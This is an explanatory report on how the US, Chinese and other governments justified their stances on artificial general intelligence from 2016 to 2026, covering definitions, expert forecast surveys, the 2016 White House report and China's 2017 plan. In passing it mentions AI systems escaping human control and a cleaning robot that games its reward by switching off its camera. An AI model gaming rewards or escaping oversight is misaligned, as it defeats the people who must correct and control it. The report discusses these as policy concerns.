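# How governments justify their stance on artificial general intelligence, 2016 to 2026

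## What governments mean by AGI and by making it a priority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Between 2016 and 2026, governments took very different positions on it. In 2016 the White House thought it was decades away. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress wanted a crash programme to build it, and a year later Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for it. China, Britain, the European Union and India took other positions. The reasons officials gave depend on what each of them took AGI to mean, and on their assumptions about when it will come, what it will do and who else is trying to build it.

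### The terms

Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research group that tests AI models, he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2016, the White House used a broader wording, close to the one at the start of this section.

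Other definitions use different measures. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", which is equal to an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which is better than every skilled person. On that scale, the chatbots of the time counted as "Emerging AGI". A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which appears in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. METR also lists financial tests, including $100 billion in profits, which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on, and 10% growth in the world economy, which came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

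Many of these definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that a company's definition tends to become tied to the features of its own best model. A government that adopts such a definition lets the company decide, to some extent, when AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term differently, making "Super Intelligence" the US government's name for all AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Frontier AI means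 the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because some frontier AI always exists, it is much easier to regulate than a kind of AI that may or may not exist.

A change of definition can move the date of arrival by decades. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The same year, 2,778 AI experts answered a survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. They gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. No new fact about the technology separates those two dates. One standard asks whether a system is general at all, and the other asks whether it beats people at almost everything. So a timeline, meaning an estimate of when AGI or something like it will arrive, is worth little to an official who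 doesn't know the definition behind it. (It is worth more if it comes as probabilities by date and not as a single year.)

### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are already AGI by any standard we would apply to a person. They started from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and judged the models by what they do, as people judge each other.

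Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers in the evidence they present: ordinary literacy and conversation at the bottom, then expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery at the top. In their view, the models had reached the expert tier, and requiring revolutionary discovery would hold machines to a standard that hardly any human could meet.

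In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores with general intelligence. They say older definitions required flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues reached their verdict by weakening this standard. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when evidence was thin, people withheld judgment while the models still answered confidently. They also object that the models have no persistent goals and rely on humans to set up and correct their work.

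Chen and colleagues concede the point about goals but say it doesn't matter, giving the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. Several philosophers thought this dismissed the point too quickly. In the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner noted that many people consider the ability to form and pursue new goals part of general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues give very little argument against them. Daniel Story said they were inconsistent to define AGI by what humans can do but call it anthropocentric bias to require the physical skills that humans have.

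The complaint about new situations is now less convincing. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which builds tests of how efficiently machines learn, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on OpenAI's new model. The test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in a minimal set-up and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's tools for carrying its reasoning forward. With those tools and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because its definition requires a system to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

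Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined the term.

A government doesn't have to settle this, because a model that only answers questions can still take over office work or help someone plan a cyberattack, whether or not it understands what it is doing. The dispute over goals still matters in practice, because loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is mainly a worry about systems that act on their own.

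### Four stances

One stance is to race to build AGI. Its supporters think that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Some expect an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so that a lead of a few months could become enormous. This thinking was current when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. The argument depends on race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other will lose, so it assumes that a rival is also racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet bent on reaching superintelligence first, and add that a race could end with humans on neither side in control.

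Preparing for AGI requires much weaker premises. Officials need only think that AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving within their planning period, and that some of the work is better done early. Congress acted on something like this view in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It told the Pentagon to form a committee of very senior officials and to write policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also consider how humans could override such systems and what adversaries are doing.

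A government can also treat AGI as distant, as the White House did in 2016. This stance also depends on the premise that waiting would do little harm, though people tend to argue about the date instead. Even if AGI is thirty years away, it can deserve attention now if preparing for it would take thirty years, or if nobody can count on a clear warning.

Finally, a government can reject AGI as a category and govern particular uses of AI, such as in hiring, medicine or weapons. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for this approach. It praises the White House for leaving the term out of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, because it considers AGI an arbitrary label and thinks policy should concentrate on careful, evidence-based adoption. This view is compatible with AGI being near, but it assumes that rules for each use, taken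 together, cover the dangers that matter. They may not cover the worst danger if it comes from a system's generality, for instance from an AI that escapes control before anyone has put it to a particular use.

The United States held several of these stances at once. The Action Plan left AGI out in July 2025. Section 1535 became law under the same administration that December, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These stances can be compatible. A government might think that diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, government and the military, deserves most of its effort, and still want a few people working on what happens if AGI arrives. But sometimes the stances differ simply because different people were speaking.

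Making AGI a priority requires more than this. A government has to give something up for it, such as money, senior officials' time or a policy it would otherwise have preferred. Spending on AI is not necessarily spending on AGI, because a government that had never heard of AGI could still have good reasons to buy chatbots for its tax office, and probably to build data centres.

### Who speaks for a government

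A president or prime minister can direct policy but speaks to many audiences, often briefly. Security staff, who in Washington work mainly through the National Security Council, think about AI in terms of rivals and weapons, and keep much of their reasoning secret. Science advisers, such as those in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, are closer to the research but usually control little money. Legislatures write the laws and approve the spending, though a single member can introduce a bill that never passes. Advisory commissions can only make recommendations.

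These are easily confused. Rendall and colleagues quote the US-China commission, Trump, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to show that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Of the three, only Trump can give orders to a federal agency, and his quoted remark was about AI, not AGI.

### What counts as evidence of a stance

The table ranks several kinds of official evidence by how firmly they commit a government. The last column separately describes what each kind can reveal about the government's reasons.

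| Evidence | What it commits a government to | How long it lasts | What it reveals about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal duties | Until repeal or an expiry date | Little, since legislators vote for the same text from different motives |
| Budget | Money | Often a single year | Little directly, but it shows what officials were willing to pay |
| Executive order | Tasks for agencies | Until a president revokes it | Something, from a statement of purpose meant for the public |
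| Strategy | Intentions | As long as orders and money follow | A good deal, since it usually argues its case |
| Speech or post | Almost nothing | Until the next one | What the speaker wants an audience to believe |
| Later recollection | Nothing | Does not apply | Sometimes the most candid account, but with hindsight and self-defence mixed in |

Even a statute may commit a government to rather little. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to meet at least every three months and the deputy secretary of defence to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It provides no money and expires at the end of 2027. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence, so the committee has to work out for itself what it is planning for. The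 news site DefenseScoop used a definition from IBM when it explained the provision in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

Legislative proposals are even weaker evidence. A March 2026 list of Senate submissions for the next defence act, in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), included a proposal that the Pentagon's annual report on China assess progress toward AGI. This is good evidence that somebody in Congress cared about the question, but it doesn't show that Congress as a whole did.

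Executive orders can make agencies move quickly. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI gave some agencies thirty days to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But a later president can revoke an order without asking Congress. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI policy within days of taking office, and he mentioned the revocation in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

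### Stated and operative reasons

The reason officials give for a policy may not be why they adopted it. They choose arguments that will win over the people whose support they need, and those people may want the policy for reasons of their own.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) under faster AI adoption. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the same section as a win and presents it as preparation for the risks of future AI. Both descriptions fit the text, but a reader of only the first would conclude that Congress wanted the Pentagon to use more AI, while a reader of only the second would conclude that Congress was worried about where AI was heading.

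Final texts also omit the bargaining that produced them. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The committee in the enacted law has "Artificial Intelligence Futures" in its name, though AGI remains among its duties. Somebody may have thought the term sounded like science fiction, or the drafters may have wanted a wider remit; the two texts don't show which. In the June 2026 order, the administration asks for a month of access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

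Drafts and lobbying records can help show whether a government's stated reason was its real one. So can recollections, if several people who disagreed at the time give the same account. Researchers can also check whether officials change the policy when the facts behind the stated reason change. If officials say they are acting because AGI is near, then keep the same policy after deciding it is decades away, they were probably acting for some other reason.

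## 2016: the White House calls AGI decades away

On 12 October 2016, three months before it left office, the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. A subcommittee formed that May wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most of the text deals with topics such as self-driving cars, drones, jobs and biased software, and about a page covers AGI, or "General AI".

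The council judged that General AI was at least decades away. In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, meaning before late 2036. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

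The council gave four reasons. Private-sector experts agreed that AGI was distant, a "broad chasm" separated it from the narrow AI of the day, and people had a long history of predicting it too early. The council also argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears about AGI were justified. If that last argument holds, the date hardly matters, so the other three reasons, which concern only the date, aren't needed.

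### The expert consensus

The council had grounds for speaking of a consensus. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, told the White House that most researchers in the field were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superhuman AI was decades away and might never come. Both comments appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. AAAI had an interest in calming fears, since it also asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". But researchers who answered a confidential survey that year also gave late dates.

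The council's evidence supports "decades away" but not the stronger claim that AGI was "very unlikely in the next 20 years". The expert estimates in its footnote 14 ranged from 2030, which was only fourteen years away, to centuries in the future.

Elsewhere in the report, the council cited *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they had asked 549 people when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The group consisted of people at conferences they had organised or hosted, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The median answers from the 170 who replied were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A straight line between the first two dates gives a chance of about 40% by 2036. The most-cited authors gave later dates, with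 10% by 2024 and 50% by 2050, and the same method gives almost 30% by 2036.

About two-thirds of the survey's replies came from the conference groups, and being able to do most professions is an easier standard than performing the full range of cognitive tasks. Holdren and Smith could fairly have cited both points as reasons to distrust the survey, but the council offered no better survey.

A better survey was already under way. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter standard than the council's. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. This is good evidence that the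 council described the field's view correctly when it said "decades". However, the same rough straight line gives a chance of a little over 20% by 2036, which most people wouldn't call very unlikely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two repeats of the survey, in 2022 and 2023. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, and a small recalculation changed it to 2060.

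| Survey | Replies | 10% chance of machines doing the tasks | 50% chance of machines doing the tasks | 50% chance that machines could do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 (most professions only) | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

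The 50% date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the new venues held much the same views as the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump.

### How the question changes the answer

The last two columns of the table show answers to almost the same question. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the two dates were about 70 years apart. In a preprint on that survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know why. People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". They may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although they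 were told to consider only what was feasible. Those asked about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. The researchers asked half the participants by what year they would give the event a 50% chance, and asked the other half how likely it was within periods such as ten, twenty or fifty years. Both questions are meant to measure the same belief, but in 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves, giving each wording equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the 2040 implied by the first group and the 2057 implied by the second.

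Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this to take 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. The White House probably heard mostly from Americans, and therefore from some of the most sceptical researchers in the world.

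### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Some of the best-known forecasts have since moved to within a few years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

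Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

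Their main evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI probably accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. This is a single estimate for one company, and METR said the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

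The defence press noticed within days. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027. Other forecasters are less sure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are overreacting. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

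The latest date comes from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as beating the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions, since a system could take over AI research well before it could do 90% of non-physical work, but much of it must be real disagreement.

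Officials today could still find experts who think AGI is decades away, but they could not cite a consensus for that view. They also could not count on AI researchers to be reassuring about the risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

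### The chasm between narrow and general AI

In 2016, a system that played Go could do nothing else. The National Science and Technology Council said that each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend a narrow system into a general one. It added that decades of attempts to build general AI had made little progress. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, called such narrow systems "idiot savants". In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (Bundy, 2017), he agreed that progress towards AGI had been disappointing and saw no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future.

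This was an accurate description of the technology. But getting from "broad chasm" to "decades" also requires an assumption about how fast the field is moving, and the council's own evidence on speed was mixed. It noted that in four years the best error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen from 26% to 3.5%, compared with 5% for humans, at a pace that "surprised AI experts".

The council had also asked researchers what would show that AGI was getting closer, and their answers have held up well. Some said one sign would be a single system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the cleaning in a house. Others expected a single method to replace several. The technical challenge they named most often was transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned from one task to pick up another quickly. The council's example was a model that learned to translate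 English into Spanish and could soon translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Large language models later used one general method to do something very close to this. (The house-cleaning robot is a harder test, and a chatbot doesn't help with it.) So the chasm narrowed through an approach that researchers had described to the White House in advance, though they couldn't say when anyone would take it.

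### A history of over-optimism

In footnote 14, the National Science and Technology Council noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The footnote also cited wildly optimistic early predictions about machine translation. In another footnote, the Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which expected General AI about 20 years after the prediction was made.

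If forecasters have kept saying "20 years" for six decades, it makes sense to discount the next one who says it. But the same footnote also cites a large review of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The White House's own forecast, "very unlikely in the next 20 years", also looked more than ten years ahead. A bad record is a reason to lean towards later dates, but also to be unsure of any date, including a late one.

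Later results are mixed. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 milestones with the 2016 survey, and researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, so the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about some tasks. More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow, and the slightly over-optimistic forecasts came mostly from the heads of AI companies.

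Very bold forecasts can still overestimate the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure the pair later revised to about 75%. That overestimate is much smaller than Simon's.

### The same policies either way

The council wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The council said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on longer-term ones.

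Part of this is clearly right, because some safety research is useful whatever one believes about AGI. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might learn to switch off its own camera. Companies that sell cleaning robots have to solve this problem, and so do people who worry about a superintelligence that follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent.

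But for the policies to be almost exactly the same, there must be hardly any worthwhile preparation that is useful only if AGI comes. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Suppose that an unprepared country will lose 100 units if AGI arrives in the next 20 years. Preparation takes 4 units, reduces that loss to 80, and has no other benefit. Suppose also that waiting for a clear warning leaves too little time, so the government has to prepare now or not at all. If the chance of AGI in the period is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* without preparation and 80*p* + 4 with it, counting the 4 units spent. Preparing is better when *p* is more than 20%.

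| Chance of AGI in the period | Expected saving from preparing | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The right policy does depend on the forecast. An official who believes Holdren and Smith should save the money, but one who trusts the survey in the same report, which gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2036, should spend it.

The council would be right if preparation brought enough ordinary benefit, such as better computer security. With 3 units of such benefit, the net cost of preparing is 1, and preparing is worthwhile at any chance above 5%. With more than 4 units, the government should prepare whatever it thinks about AGI, and this is the kind of policy the council had in mind.

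A timely warning also helps the council's case. Suppose the government has an even chance of getting one early enough to prepare just as effectively, and there are no false alarms. Waiting then gains 16 units (20 saved, minus 4 for preparing) in half the cases where AGI comes, so it is worth 8*p*. Preparing now is worth 20*p* − 4, which is more only if *p* exceeds a third. If a warning is certain, the government should always wait.

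President Obama seems to have expected some warning before general intelligence arrived. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes, he said it was prudent to think about benchmarks that would show it "developing on the horizon". He said that if it came over three or five decades, people would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". The council also wanted the government to watch for milestones at home and abroad, and asked industry to report any likely to be reached soon. This seems slightly at odds with the claim that the policies would be the same either way, because an early warning is of little use if it doesn't change policy. The council may have meant only that the policies were the same for now.

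### Reactions in 2016

MIRI, a likely critic, called the outcome "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and backed research on longer-term problems. Its disagreement appears in a comment that one of its researchers, Andrew Critch, submitted before the report came out. Critch wrote that machine-learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened, which was useful at the time but the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine. He argued that somebody should start developing a theory for reasoning about such a machine before anyone switched it on. This work is close to the preparation in the example, since it takes a long time and would be worth much less if AGI never came.

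Bill Hibbard, who had argued for public control of advanced AI since 2002, criticized the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016). He complained that it likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing, when the right comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew better and didn't want to alarm the public. He argued that their transparency proposals were weak because they had understated the stakes. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to try to detect powerful systems as it does nuclear weapons.

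Hibbard argues that machines will surpass us on the grounds that the mind has a physical basis, but this shows at most that they could, not that they will soon. His point about the stakes doesn't depend on a near date, though. If the loss in the example is 1,000 units and preparation still removes a fifth of it, preparing is worthwhile at any chance above 2%, and even "very unlikely" may not be a good enough reason to wait. The council had some evidence that the stakes were high, because Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 31% that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity in the long run. The council's summary of the survey includes the dates but not this probability.

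The best defence of the report is that nobody in 2016 knew what useful preparation would look like. Leading researchers had told the White House that there was "no clear path toward General AI", and it is hard to write rules for a machine when no one can say how it will work. The example assumes that spending 4 units removes a fifth of the loss. If it removes only a fiftieth, it saves at most 2 units, which is less than it costs even if AGI is certain. Funding research, watching for milestones and building up safety engineering were sensible under those conditions, and they cost little. Bundy thought the report brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate, and on the whole he was right. This defence is much weaker for officials who argued in 2025 that AGI was far away.

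The defence justifies the council's recommendations better than it justifies the confidence of the covering letter. It also doesn't address a gap in the plan to watch for milestones. The council asked its subcommittee to keep the list up to date and report to senior officials, but it didn't say how policy should change when each milestone was reached, so a later administration could see all of them reached and still have no instruction to act.

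## 2017 to 2021: AI becomes a contest between states

Nine months after the Obama administration's report, China's government published a plan for AI with targets and dates. By 2021, a commission set up by the US Congress was writing that America had to win an AI competition with China. Both governments were mostly concerned with ordinary AI rather than AGI. Both described their aim as leadership, but they did not always distinguish between having a large share of the market, having a stronger army, and being first to build something decisive.

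### China's plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets targets in three steps, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy.

| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
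| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | World-leading, and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The sums are targets for the size of the industry, not government budgets. The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year to get from the 2020 target to the 2030 one. The State Council expected companies to choose the technical approaches, and it expected most of the money to come from markets.

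The State Council gave several reasons for wanting this. Economic growth had slowed and the population was ageing. AI could improve schools, hospitals and courts, and help the authorities keep order by tracking changes in the public's mood. The State Council also cited foreign competition, writing that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative, so China had to do the same. American officials soon made this argument about China.

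The State Council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their work, and wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. In the plan, it claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in the number of scientific papers and patents, but admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

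Outside China, the 2030 goal in the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) got most of the attention. It is slightly stronger in English translation than in the original. Chinese has no articles, and the word that DigiChina translates as "primary" can also mean "major", so the goal could also be read as "a major world centre for AI innovation", which would leave room for other countries. But this ambiguity is weak evidence of a more modest aim, because the State Council also wanted a "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of the technology.

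### What the plan says about general intelligence

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, appears once in the plan, in a box of research topics in eight fields. Under "big data intelligence theory", the State Council lists mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI. DigiChina translated the term as "common AI", so people reading the plan in English could easily miss it. The State Council set no date or target for general AI.

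Two other passages come close to describing artificial general intelligence. In one, the State Council asks for machine learning with a strong ability to generalise. In the other, it asks for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but these systems combine people and machines, with a human in the loop.

American analysts have drawn very different conclusions from this. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, holds that China announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI. Its researchers support this with a review of scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, which found a significant body of Chinese work on technologies that might lead to AGI. Those papers are good evidence of what Chinese scientists were doing, but much weaker evidence of what the State Council meant in 2017, before any of them were published.

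The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes the same line from the box and calls generalisable intelligence a "core research target" of the plan. "Core" seems too strong for one topic in a long list. The article later states that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, which is wrong as it stands because the plan uses the term.

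Part of the dispute is about translation. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an invented debate from 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic says the Chinese term for AGI can simply mean general-purpose AI, a system that does several kinds of task. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject this. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

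Hannas and Chang may well be right about the word. But even if the State Council meant AGI in the full sense, it only listed some theory about AGI as worth studying, which a government can do without expecting AGI soon or organising its policy around it. ChinaTalk's sceptic has a better argument, which is that officials' priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

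The plan's own translators disagreed about its importance. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* recalls that the four of them offered three views. One was that the plan continued a tradition of central planning and was "not a moonshot". Another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) adds that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. On that account, officials were partly endorsing something that was already happening.

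### The first Trump administration

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed executive order 13859, on American leadership in AI. GovLoop, a site for people who work in government, presented it as a response to doubts about whether the United States could stay ahead while China invested heavily. The order justifies continued leadership on grounds of economic security, national security, and the chance to shape AI around the world in line with American "values, policies, and priorities".

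None of these reasons requires AGI. The economic one would hold even if AI only improved factories and search engines. The one about values assumes that whoever leads in a technology can influence its rules. This is plausible for technical standards, where the companies with the most customers often set the terms. The State Council had the same idea when it encouraged Chinese firms to lead in writing international standards. The assumption is less plausible for how other governments use AI, because a country can buy American software and still use it to watch its citizens.

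### The National Security Commission on AI

A defence bill in 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise policymakers. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. In its final report in March 2021, the commission wrote that America "must win the AI competition" with China, and that China's plans, resources and progress should worry all Americans.

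The commission's argument was about power in general. VentureBeat reports that the commission considered China the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten the technological dominance on which American economic and military power rests. The commission called $40 billion for AI research and development a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending. It wanted the same attitude that built the interstate highways in the 1950s, which is a slightly odd comparison for a race, because highways are useful regardless of what other countries build.

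Chinascope lists the commission's proposals for winning the technology competition, including a strategy run from the White House, measures to attract foreign talent, new intellectual property policies, and a domestic base for designing and making chips. The commission also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The defence part of its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has chapters on warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence work, technical staff, and establishing justified confidence in AI systems. These proposals and topics would be worth considering even if AGI were a long way off.

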